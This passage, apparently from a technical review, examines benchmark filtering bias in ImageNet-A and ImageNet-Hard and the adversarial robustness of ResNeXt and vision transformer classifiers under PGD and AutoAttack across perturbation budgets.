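Going from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest and longest cut the ResNet-101x3's error by 20 to 30% on test sets of difficult natural or corrupted images. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the ResNet-101x3, at a fixed dataset and training length, cut error by 5 to 20%. A larger network helped more when it also had more images and longer training. On the smaller datasets, very long training could worsen results, probably through overfitting. A second series, on subsets of Google's internal JFT collection, gave similar results with less overfitting.

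The same relative cut in error can produce very different gains in accuracy. Cutting error by a quarter raises a network's accuracy from 10% to 32.5%, or from 80% to 85%. Some of the large rise in ImageNet-A scores therefore reflects their low starting point, because the filter left almost the whole accuracy range open for improvement.

Djolonga and colleagues also looked for what improves with scale. They pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 plain backgrounds, varying the position, size and rotation, to make 611,608 test pictures. With more pretraining images, accuracy became more even across positions, sizes and angles, and the change was larger in the larger network. The improvement was largest for small objects covering 10 to 20% of the picture. They did not test pixel attacks and described worst-case perturbations as a related but distinct problem.

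### What filtering does to a score

Djolonga and colleagues noted that ImageNet-A has a strong selection bias, because its contents depend on a particular model. The effect is easy to write down. Let $f$ be the filtering network and $g$ the network under test. Ignoring the later selection by hand, the score of $g$ on the filtered set is

$$P(g \text{ right} \mid f \text{ wrong}) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(f \text{ wrong})}$$

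The score can rise because $g$ makes fewer mistakes than $f$, or because it makes them on different photographs. Suppose the two networks are equally accurate, each wrong on 100 of 1,000 photographs, and both are wrong on 40 of the same ones. On a test set made of the 100 failures of $f$, $g$ scores 60% and $f$ scores 0%. If the test set were made of the failures of $g$ instead, $f$ would score 60% and $g$ would score 0%.

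Networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can score very differently on ImageNet-A. In measurements by Taesiri and colleagues, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32 both had a clean accuracy of 75.75%, but ResNet-50 scored 0.21% on ImageNet-A and ViT-B/32 scored 9.64%. CLIP scored 71.28% with a slightly lower clean accuracy of 75.03%.

CLIP's lead is too large to come merely from making errors on different images. It correctly labels most photographs in a collection that ResNet-50 misclassified even with ten crops. It does this without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing each image with short text descriptions of the categories. However, some of the test photographs, or closely related ones, may have been in its training data, because ImageNet-A came from public websites and CLIP learned from internet images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* raises the same concern about ImageNet-R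 and Instagram pretraining, since Instagram contains many drawings and other renditions.

Filtering should also bend the curve of ImageNet-A score against clean accuracy. Photographs too hard for ResNet-50 are mostly too hard for weaker networks, so scores should stay near zero up to ResNet-50's level and climb only beyond it. The published numbers fit this. From AlexNet to the retrained ResNet-50, clean accuracy rises by about 20 percentage points and the ImageNet-A score by less than half a point. From that ResNet-50 to the standard-trained ResNeXt-101, clean accuracy rises by 3.2 points, to 79.3%, and the ImageNet-A score by 8, to 10.2%. Beyond the level of the ResNet-50 used for filtering, an ordinary gain in general ability can therefore raise the score fivefold.

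A broader survey also suggests that training data plays a special role. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most techniques gave no robustness to natural changes in the data, and robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise or pixel attacks, often carried over little or not at all. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which helped in several cases but was still far from closing the gap to performance on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes the general claim about synthetic methods, based on its ImageNet-R results. The two studies agree on ImageNet-A, where training on distorted images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by less than two points.

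### Failures that a better crop removes

A standard classifier is given one view of a photograph, made by shrinking it until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 by 224. If the object is small or off to one side, the network gets few pixels of it. Taesiri and colleagues asked how many errors would disappear with a better view. They resized each image to 36 scales and cropped it around nine points at each scale, giving 324 views, and counted an image as solvable if a network labelled at least one view correctly. They then searched for the 36 views that together solved the most images.

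| Network | ImageNet-A, standard view | ImageNet-A, best of 36 views |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 31.37% |
| VGG 16 | 2.69% | 46.69% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.37% | 47.48% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.68% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.64% | 68.43% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 97.16% |

More than half of ResNet-50's failures disappear, as do nine in ten of CLIP's. The bend also disappears, and ResNet-50 again outperforms the weaker convolutional networks, as expected from its clean accuracy. The ten-crop filter had shifted the view around each photograph without zooming in, so pictures of small objects could pass.

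These figures are upper limits, because the test uses the right answer to pick the winning view. Extra tries also help random guessing. Choosing among 200 labels at random for each of 36 views would give at least one correct label on about 17% of photographs, well below every network in the table. With all 324 views, random guessing would reach about 80%, so ResNet-50's 66.68% and ViT-B/32's 78.03% are very weak evidence of recognition ability.

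When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the centre, without using the correct label to choose the crop, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from well under 1% to 14.58%, and ViT-B/32 reached 24.69%. ImageNet-A has a marked centre bias. ResNet-50 could solve about 25 percentage points more of its images from views around the central position than from views around the worst of the other eight positions. For ImageNet and ImageNet-R, the difference was between one and five percentage points. Zooming to the centre did not help CLIP, which seems to need some background around an object.

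Some crops would let a network classify these photographs correctly, but the network mostly cannot identify them. MEMO adjusts a network separately for each test image until it gives one confident answer across 16 altered copies of that image. With random zoomed-in crops as the copies, MEMO raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.00% to 1.31%, and that of a network trained with two stronger augmentation methods from 7.97% to 13.61%.

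In related earlier work, Djolonga and colleagues found that choosing the best input resolution for the test significantly raised ImageNet-A scores for most of their networks, and that a short round of fine-tuning at that resolution often raised them further. Together with their pasted-object experiment, this suggests that scale improves ImageNet-A scores partly through better handling of small objects. That is a real improvement in recognition, though a narrower one than the set's name suggests, and it has no obvious bearing on an attack that can change every pixel of a well-framed object.

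### ImageNet-Hard

Because cropping solves so many of the photographs, Taesiri and colleagues built a harder test from images that cropping did not solve. They ran all 324 views of every image in ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and several other test sets through CLIP ViT-L/14, and kept the 13,925 images for which CLIP failed on every view. They removed 295 that were plainly unusable, such as an entirely black picture labeled "great white shark". The first author then flagged 3,133 as ambiguous, and the team dropped 2,280 of these after 41 students had reviewed them. Removing 370 more from overlapping categories, such as "tub" and "bathtub", left 10,980 images.

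| Network | ImageNet-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, the filtering network | 1.86% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at higher resolution | 2.02% |
| AlexNet | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.74% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an independently trained version of CLIP | 15.60% |
| ViT-B/32 | 18.52% |
| EfficientNet-L2, with 800-pixel inputs | 39.00% |

AlexNet, from 2012, scores four times as high as CLIP on the photographs that CLIP misclassified. This reverses their order on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified and where CLIP scored forty times as high as AlexNet. OpenCLIP has the same design as the filtering network but scores eight times as high, which shows that the particular training run matters. A low score on a filtered set partly reflects which network did the filtering.

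EfficientNet-L2, the best of the networks tested in 2023, reaches 88.40% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Networks with higher input resolution tended to score higher, but enlarging the images with a generative model and shrinking them again did not help. Taesiri and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to sort EfficientNet-L2's errors by how close the wrong label was to the right one. It classed 39.4% as related, such as one kind of fish taken for another, and 60.6% as unrelated, such as a llama labelled as a plectrum. They also estimate that 14.7% of the labels in the set are wrong or doubtful, so even a perfect classifier might score only about 85%.

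## ResNeXt models trained on a billion Instagram images

In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) tested five classifiers on ImageNet-A and against PGD attacks. None had trained on attacked images. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 10.2% for the smallest model, trained only on ImageNet, to 61.0% for the largest, which had also trained on about a billion Instagram images. Against 50 steps of PGD at a budget of about 15/255, none of the five exceeded 0.3% accuracy.

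### One change of data and three changes of width

A ResNeXt is a ResNet whose blocks split their filters into parallel groups. All five networks have 101 layers and 32 groups, with 8, 16, 32 or 48 channels per group. Facebook Research released the Instagram-trained networks on its *WSL Images* page, which lists their parameter counts as 88 million to 829 million.

Orhan tested two versions of the 8-channel network, one trained on ImageNet alone and one pretrained on Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The 16-, 32- and 48-channel networks were all pretrained on Instagram images. The study therefore varies training data and network size separately.

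Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues built the Instagram networks at Facebook and described them in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018). They gathered 940 million public pictures that carried at least one of about 1,500 hashtags, merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and trained each network to predict a picture's hashtags. The method is called weakly supervised because nobody checked whether the hashtags described the pictures. The team then replaced each network's last layer with one for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and continued training on ImageNet.

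The 1,500 hashtags were chosen to match ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the extra pictures mostly showed the kinds of things that are in ImageNet. With about a billion pictures, pretraining on these hashtags gave higher ImageNet accuracy than pretraining on 17,000 more general ones, but lower accuracy on a test with 9,000 categories.

Orhan attributes any difference between the two 8-channel networks to their training data, but training length could also explain it. Mahajan and colleagues increased the number of image views with the size of the dataset, from 120 passes over 1.2 million images to two passes over 3.5 billion. By that rule, training on 940 million images would take about two billion views, more than ten times as many as an ordinary ImageNet run. Djolonga and colleagues later varied training data and training length separately, but Orhan had to work with the networks that Facebook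 had released.

The design also lacks a wide network trained only on ImageNet. Widening seems to improve clean accuracy little without more training images. With ImageNet training alone, Mahajan and colleagues' 16-channel network reached 79.6%, compared with 79.3% for Orhan's 8-channel network. With Instagram pretraining, widening from 8 to 16 channels raised clean accuracy from 82.2% to 84.2%.

### ImageNet-A

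| Channels per group | Training images | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ImageNet | 88 | 79.3% | 10.2% |
| 8 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 88 | 82.2% | 45.4% |
| 16 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 193 | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| 32 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 466 | 85.1% | 58.1% |
| 48 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 829 | 85.4% | 61.0% |

Training on the Instagram images added 35 percentage points with no change in the number of parameters. Widening the model to more than nine times as many parameters added another 16 points, with each widening adding less than the last. The change in training therefore accounts for about 70% of the total rise.

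Calibration error, the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, also fell. On ImageNet-A it was 54.5 percentage points for the ImageNet-trained network, 26.8 for its Instagram-trained counterpart and 17.6 for the widest network.

The bend that filtering puts in the ImageNet-A curve enlarges these gains. Taori and colleagues, whose survey included Instagram-trained ResNeXts, measured how steep it is: above ResNet-50's level, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. To separate robustness from general ability, they fitted a curve that predicts a standard model's accuracy on a new test set from its clean accuracy, and called any excess over the prediction effective robustness:

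$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the fitted curve. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set and not filtered against any network. Several Instagram-trained ResNeXts had an excess of only 1.5 percentage points on it. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection had an excess of −0.23 points, so a very large training set does not guarantee even a small excess.

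As with CLIP, the training images may have included some of the test photographs. Mahajan and colleagues searched their data for duplicates and found copies of 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, too few to matter. They did this in 2018, before ImageNet-A existed, so their search did not cover that test set.

### The same networks under attack

Orhan defined the budget as the largest pixel change divided by the picture's largest pixel value. A budget of 0.06 is about 15/255 for a picture that contains a fully bright pixel, and somewhat less for a darker picture. The white-box attack was PGD, run for 10 steps and then for up to 50. For the transfer attack, Orhan ran 10 steps of PGD on a ResNeXt-50, a smaller model from the same family trained on ImageNet, and tested the five networks on the resulting images.

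| Network | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack, 0.06 | PGD, 10 steps, 0.06 | PGD, 50 steps, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 channels, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 69.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 8 channels, Instagram | 82.2% | 78.3% | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| 16 channels, Instagram | 84.2% | 80.7% | 40.7% | 0.3% |
| 32 channels, Instagram | 85.1% | 82.0% | 30.6% | 0.1% |
| 48 channels, Instagram | 85.4% | 82.6% | 29.7% | 0.0% |

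The transfer attack lowered accuracy by 9.4 points for the ImageNet-trained network, 3.9 points for the same architecture trained on Instagram images and 2.8 points for the widest network. Much of that difference may come from the choice of source network, which was trained only on ImageNet. Its adversarial images probably transfer best to a network trained on the same images. The widest network was 82.6% accurate under the transfer attack, but its accuracy fell to zero when the attack used its own gradients.

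### Why ten steps looked like robustness

There were good reasons to take the 10-step column seriously. The attack left the ImageNet-trained network with no correct answers, while the Instagram-trained network, with the same layers and number of parameters, kept 34.4% accuracy. The 16-channel network's 40.7% was well above the 27.9% reported for adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains on attacked images and penalises differences between a network's logits on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Orhan wrote that training on more data seemed to improve adversarial robustness automatically.

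The widest Instagram network kept less accuracy under worst-case perturbations than the narrowest, which has about a ninth as many parameters. This suggests that a larger network is not necessarily more robust.

Orhan then ran the attack for 50 steps with the same budget, and accuracy fell to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Almost all the images that were still classified correctly after ten steps therefore had fooling perturbations within the budget that the shorter attack had missed. The step size explains part of this. It was about 2/255 (the paper prints 2/225), so a pixel value needs seven or eight steps to move from its starting point to the edge of the budget. A value that went to the wrong edge would need roughly fifteen more to reach the other one. Ten steps are therefore enough only when the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

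The Instagram networks beat the 27.9% reported for adversarial logit pairing, but that was a doubtful benchmark, because the defence had gone through the same reversal a year earlier. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released version with up to 1,000 steps of PGD at 16/255 and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. The loss surface around a picture was bumpier in the defended network than in a standard-trained one, so the attack took more steps to converge, but at 16/255 the accuracy of both fell to roughly zero. The defence's inventors replied that their 27.9% came from other networks, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that two related methods that need less computation only made the attacker's search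 harder. They found that adversarial logit pairing itself gave some real robustness, though much less than its inventors had claimed.

Orhan did not map the loss surface of the Instagram networks, so the idea that it is bumpy is a guess. The vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein described are probably not the main cause, because an attack stalled by them would not have improved with forty more steps.

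### An adversarially trained network for comparison

An adversarially trained network also loses accuracy as the attack gets longer, but the loss levels off. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-152 entirely on images attacked with 30 steps of PGD at 16/256, and added blocks that smooth out noise in the network's intermediate layers. Its clean accuracy was 65.3%. They then attacked it at the same budget for increasing numbers of steps:

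| PGD steps | Robust accuracy at 16/256 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55.7% |
| 50 | 47.9% |
| 100 | 45.5% |
| 2,000 | 42.6% |

Going from 10 to 50 steps reduced this network's robust accuracy by about a seventh and the best Instagram network's by more than 99%.

The accuracy levels are harder to compare than the trends. Xie and colleagues' attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, so 47.9% overstates how often the network would withstand an unrestricted attack. Orhan does not state whether the attacks on the Instagram networks were targeted. But each trend shows how one network's accuracy falls as the attack takes more steps, and there is no obvious reason for accuracy to level off sooner under a targeted attack.

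### Images that maximise one unit

Orhan also looked for signs of robustness inside the networks, with a test from Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. Let $R(x)_i$ be the response of unit $i$ in the layer just before the logits. Starting from some image $x_0$, they used gradients to find the change that raises this response most:

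$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta} R(x_0 + \delta)_i$$

In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the resulting images showed recognisable features, and a given unit produced the same kind of feature from any starting image. In a standard-trained ResNet-50, the result often looked like the starting image or contained patterns meaningless to people. If a change that people cannot interpret can drive a unit to a high value, an attacker can use the same kind of change to influence the predicted label.

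Orhan ran a slightly different version on the ImageNet-trained network and the widest Instagram network, with three starting photographs and five units each. In both networks, the images for different units looked almost identical to one another and to the starting photograph. Fifteen images per network, judged by eye, are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the 50-step attack, and the procedure that produced them does not depend on whether the attack on the label converged.

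Instagram training did make the networks rely more on outlines. On pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, the ImageNet-trained network followed the outline in 25.9% of its decisions, the same architecture trained on Instagram images in 39.1%, and the widest Instagram-trained network in 42.8%. People followed it in 95.9%.

Orhan revised the paper several times during 2019 and softened its conclusion. In an early version, Orhan wrote that simply scaling up standard classification to more data was unlikely to be enough for human-like vision, including resistance to attack. In a later version, which added the ImageNet-A results, Orhan described this as unclear.

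### What a budget of 15/255 can hide

A budget of 15/255 is nearly four times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues had already reduced a standard-trained Inception v3 to 0.7% accuracy at 16/255, so near-zero scores for the ResNeXts were to be expected. Those scores cannot show whether Instagram training moved the decision boundary a little further from real photographs. Orhan also tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, but only with the 10-step attack, which had proved unreliable on these networks.

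There is some reason to suspect such a shift. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions to the validation images, the networks' error fell from 66.6% of AlexNet's to 51.7% with training on the Instagram images, and to 45.7% in the widest network. If errors on noisy images and adversarial errors are linked, as some researchers argue, the distance to the nearest adversarial example should have grown too.

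Orhan used only PGD, before AutoAttack appeared in 2020, but a stronger attack could only have moved the 0.3% accuracy closer to zero. The weak attack does affect the 10-step column, which the longer run corrected, and the transfer column, where images made on a better-matched source network might have lowered accuracy much more.

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Google trained a network called EfficientNet-L2 on 300 million extra images labelled by an earlier network. At a budget of 16/255, its accuracy against 10 steps of PGD was 4.4%, compared with 1.1% for the same design without the extra training. Orhan's Instagram networks kept 30% to 41% against the same number of steps at nearly the same budget, which again suggests that a 10-step score depends heavily on the network and the attack settings. At 2/255 the extra training raised accuracy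 by 11%, but only against the single-step fast gradient sign method.

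## Vision transformers of three sizes

Orhan's budget of 15/255 defeated every standard-trained network, whatever its size. Shao and colleagues used budgets from about 0.26/255 to 2.55/255, small enough for some networks to keep part of their accuracy. Their main comparison covers three vision transformers with 49, 87 and 304 million parameters.

### How a vision transformer reads a picture

The vision transformer, or ViT, dates from 2020. It cuts a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of $P$ pixels a side, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. With $P = 16$, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each attention layer then recomputes every token as a weighted mixture of all the tokens:

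$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three linear transformations of the tokens, and $d$ is the length of each row of $K$. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how relevant each patch is to each other patch. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, which are used to mix the rows of $V$. A token can therefore draw on any part of the image even in the first layer, while a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

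ViT-S (small) has 8 layers, ViT-B (base) has 12 layers of the same width, and ViT-L (large) has 24 wider layers. All three were pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K, so the comparison varies the number of parameters and keeps the training images fixed. It does not keep the whole training recipe fixed, because Shao and colleagues downloaded published networks, which their designers had tuned separately.

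### Robust accuracy at four budgets

Shao and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet test images with 40 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack. Any wrong label counted as a successful attack. Clean accuracy was 77.6% for ViT-S, 75.7% for ViT-B and 79.2% for ViT-L.

| Network | Attack | 0.26/255 | 0.77/255 | 1.28/255 | 2.55/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | PGD | 55.4% | 24.6% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| ViT-B | PGD | 48.9% | 14.6% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
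| ViT-L | PGD | 55.1% | 23.4% | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| ViT-S | AutoAttack | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | AutoAttack | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L | AutoAttack | 46.6% | 8.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Whether these networks have "near-zero" robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget. Under AutoAttack, they classify 40% to 48% of the images correctly at 0.26/255, but at most 1% at 1.28/255. The larger budget is the first in the table to exceed 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an ordinary image file.

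Size makes no consistent difference to robustness. ViT-L has six times as many parameters as ViT-S, yet under AutoAttack it scores 1.5 points lower at 0.26/255 and 2.5 points higher at 0.77/255. With 1,000 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the first gap could easily be chance. The second gap, 25 images, is about two standard errors.

ViT-B is the least robust of the three at the smallest budget, by at least six points. This may be specific to the copy that Shao and colleagues attacked. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) measured 81.4% clean accuracy for a ViT-B with the same pretraining, almost six points higher than that copy's.

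### Size trends that change with the attack

Shao and colleagues also attacked several other transformer families in more than one size. The table includes T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring patches step by step before its attention layers. Each cell lists the sizes in ascending order, and the perturbation budget is 0.26/255 throughout.

| Family | Parameters (millions) | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
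| DeiT | 6, 22, 87 | 36.8%, 48.9%, 46.6% | 23.4%, 30.2%, 20.4% |
| DeiT with distillation | 6, 22, 87 | 40.6%, 52.4%, 55.6% | 31.1%, 43.1%, 42.7% |
| Swin | 28, 50, 88, 197 | 33.5%, 40.0%, 38.8%, 38.7% | 6.8%, 7.9%, 2.4%, 4.3% |
| T2T-ViT | 22, 64 | 37.1%, 47.7% | 12.9%, 20.8% |

The largest DeiT is ten points more robust than the smallest under 40-step PGD but three points less robust under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The largest Swin also leads the smallest under PGD and trails it under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have shown a benefit from scale in both families that disappears under AutoAttack.

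T2T-ViT is the exception. Its larger version is more robust under both attacks, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its higher proportion of ordinary transformer layers. In the DeiT and Swin families, the second-smallest network is the most robust under AutoAttack. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar peak at an intermediate width among standard-trained Inception networks, but here too the differences are small and each size has only one training run.

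The training recipe matters much more than size. Four of the networks share the ViT-B layout, with 12 layers and 87 million parameters. Under AutoAttack at 0.26/255, DeiT scores 20.4%, the ordinary ViT-B 39.8%, the distilled DeiT (which also learned from a convolutional network's predictions) 42.7%, and ViT-SAM 59.8%. That 39-point range is more than three times the largest gap between two sizes of any one family.

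ViT-SAM trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, using sharpness-aware minimisation. This method looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if the parameters themselves shift a little:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\nu\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \nu)$$

The formula resembles adversarial training, but it applies the worst-case change $\nu$ to the parameters and leaves the images unaltered. ViT-SAM scored 20 points higher than the ViT-B pretrained on eleven times as many images. It kept 26.0% accuracy at 0.77/255 and 8.4% at 1.28/255, and was the only one of the twenty networks whose accuracy did not fall to zero at 2.55/255.

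### Transformers against convolutional networks

At 0.26/255, the three plain ViTs kept 39.8% to 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The convolutional networks kept between 6.1% (ShuffleNet, with 2 million parameters) and 21.6% (a ResNet-50 with an added attention mechanism). VGG 16, with 138 million parameters, kept 16.7%. At 0.77/255, the ViTs scored 5.4% to 8.5%, and no convolutional network scored above 0.6%.

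The advantage doesn't extend to every transformer. Every size of Swin, which limits attention to local windows, did worse than VGG 16. ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, scored 42.4% under PGD, close to the smaller ViTs, but fell to 15.9% under AutoAttack.

Could the ViTs just be harder to attack well? Shao and colleagues ran PGD for more and more steps and found that the loss for ViT-S levelled off well below the loss for ResNet-18, which argues against an attack that stopped too early. They also used a method that relies on no attack at all. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the majority label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two most common labels have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, then no change shorter than

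$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

in the L2 norm can alter the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a trained denoiser in front of each network and $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 39.7% for ViT-S, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. The guarantee covers the denoiser and the vote together, so it says little about the bare network, but it favours the same architecture.

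The advantage nearly disappeared under ADef, an attack that slightly deforms the image instead of changing pixel values as PGD does. ViT-S kept 12.4% accuracy against it, and ResNet-18 kept 11.8%.

### A ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images

Shao and colleagues included a ResNet-50 pretrained on hashtagged Instagram pictures. Its clean accuracy was 81.2%, against 77.6% for a similar network trained only on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 0.26/255, its accuracy fell to 8.1%, and the ImageNet-only network's fell to 13.2%. At 0.77/255, the accuracies were 0.0% and 0.2%, respectively.

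The two designs differ slightly because the ImageNet network is a ResNeXt-50. A ResNeXt-50 pretrained on 100 million images is a closer match, and it kept 6.5%. Benz and colleagues compared two networks of identical design, both ResNet-50s, one trained with the Instagram pictures and one without. They ran 20 steps of PGD on ImageNet-like pictures from a 2017 attack competition. They report the share of images misclassified, so the accuracies below are 100% minus that share.

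| Network | Clean | 0.1/255 | 0.3/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 90.7% | 77.4% | 36.4% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| ViT-L | 89.3% | 77.2% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 53.9% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0% | 64.2% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, Instagram | 96.3% | 60.6% | 9.8% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The Instagram network is three points ahead on clean images but four points behind at 0.1/255 and 0.3/255. It has a small lead from 0.5/255 upwards, but this may only be because 20 attack steps were too few, as Orhan's 10 were on similar networks.

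Pretraining helped the transformers somewhat more. At 0.3/255, ViT-L kept 39.9% accuracy with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 23.0% without it, while ViT-B kept 36.4% and 31.7%. Part of this gain comes from clean accuracy, since the ViT-L trained on ImageNet alone misclassified a fifth of the unmodified images. At 1/255, pretraining raised ViT-L's accuracy by 1.3 points and slightly lowered ViT-B's. Shao and colleagues concluded that pretraining on clean images does not make transformers more robust, but they based this on pretrained convolutional networks, so the conclusion holds less firmly at the smallest budgets.

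### Fine and coarse parts of a perturbation

Some of the ViTs' advantage comes from their low sensitivity to fine detail. Shao and colleagues tested this with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to stripes a pixel or two wide (high frequencies). They ran 40 steps of PGD, deleted some of the frequencies from the finished perturbation and added the rest to the original picture $x_0$:

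$$x_{\text{filtered}} = x_0 + \text{IDCT}\big(\text{DCT}(x_{\text{adv}} - x_0) \odot M\big)$$

IDCT is the inverse transform, and the mask $M$ is one for the frequencies to keep and zero elsewhere. The low-frequency mask keeps a 32 by 32 block of the 224 by 224 coefficients, about 2% of them. The high-frequency mask keeps 192 by 192, about 73%. The table gives accuracy at 2.55/255.

| Network | Whole perturbation | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
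|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1.0% | 40.4% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.9% | 33.4% | 55.8% |
| ViT-L | 1.8% | 47.5% | 50.2% |
| ViT-B on top of a ResNet | 0.1% | 7.3% | 79.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-50, Instagram | 0.4% | 2.2% | 71.6% |

The fine part of the perturbation alone lowers the convolutional networks' accuracy nearly as much as the full perturbation does, but the plain ViTs still classify a third to a half of the images correctly. Feeding ViT-B with features from a ResNet raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0% but removed most of that tolerance. Shao and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers learn fine patterns that correlate with the labels but mean little to people, which is one version of the idea that standard training rewards fragile features.

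The perturbations were filtered only after the attack's search had finished, so an attack that searched only among high-frequency patterns would push accuracy below the reported 33% to 48%. Of the three ViTs, ViT-L was the most accurate under the high-frequency part of the perturbation and the least accurate under the low-frequency part, so greater size may shift the weakness from high to low frequencies. All three scored below 2% under the whole perturbation.

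Benz and colleagues reached a similar view of the frequencies and suggested another possible cause: a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it recognises a pattern wherever it appears. They trained three tiny networks to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one, using only one picture of each, so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it. Fooling the convolutional network took an L2 change of 12.6, and fooling the transformer took 27.8. The changes that fooled the convolutional network were stripes repeated across the whole picture, which suggests that an attacker can add evidence for the wrong label at every position.

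### Where the other studies of 2021 agree and disagree

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, reached the opposite conclusion about architecture, finding that transformers are no more secure than convolutional networks under white-box attack. They used a perturbation budget of 0.062 (about 16/255) and 1,000 images that each network classified correctly. ViT-B, ViT-L at two input resolutions, two ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, all had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, Auto-PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD with momentum.

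That budget, 16/255, is six times the largest one in Shao and colleagues' test, at which the ViTs already had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. The two results are compatible because the decision boundary of plain transformers is somewhat further from real photographs, but an attack this large goes far past it.

In Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet results, size appears to help only under the two weakest attacks. Under the single-step fast gradient sign method, accuracy rose from 23.1% for ViT-B to 27.9% for ViT-L, from 11.8% for ResNet-50 to 18.1% for ResNet-152, and from 28.7% for the smaller BiT model to 60.9% for the larger. Under BPDA, an attack designed for networks whose gradients are obscured, the larger network of each pair also did better, but none kept more than 15.2%. Under PGD, accuracy fell to zero for all six networks. Benz and colleagues saw something similar. With an attack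 that uses only the network's final decisions, fooling ViT-L took an L2 change of 7.4, compared with 4.0 for ViT-B, but with the gradient-based Carlini-Wagner attack, either network could be fooled with a change of only about 0.46.

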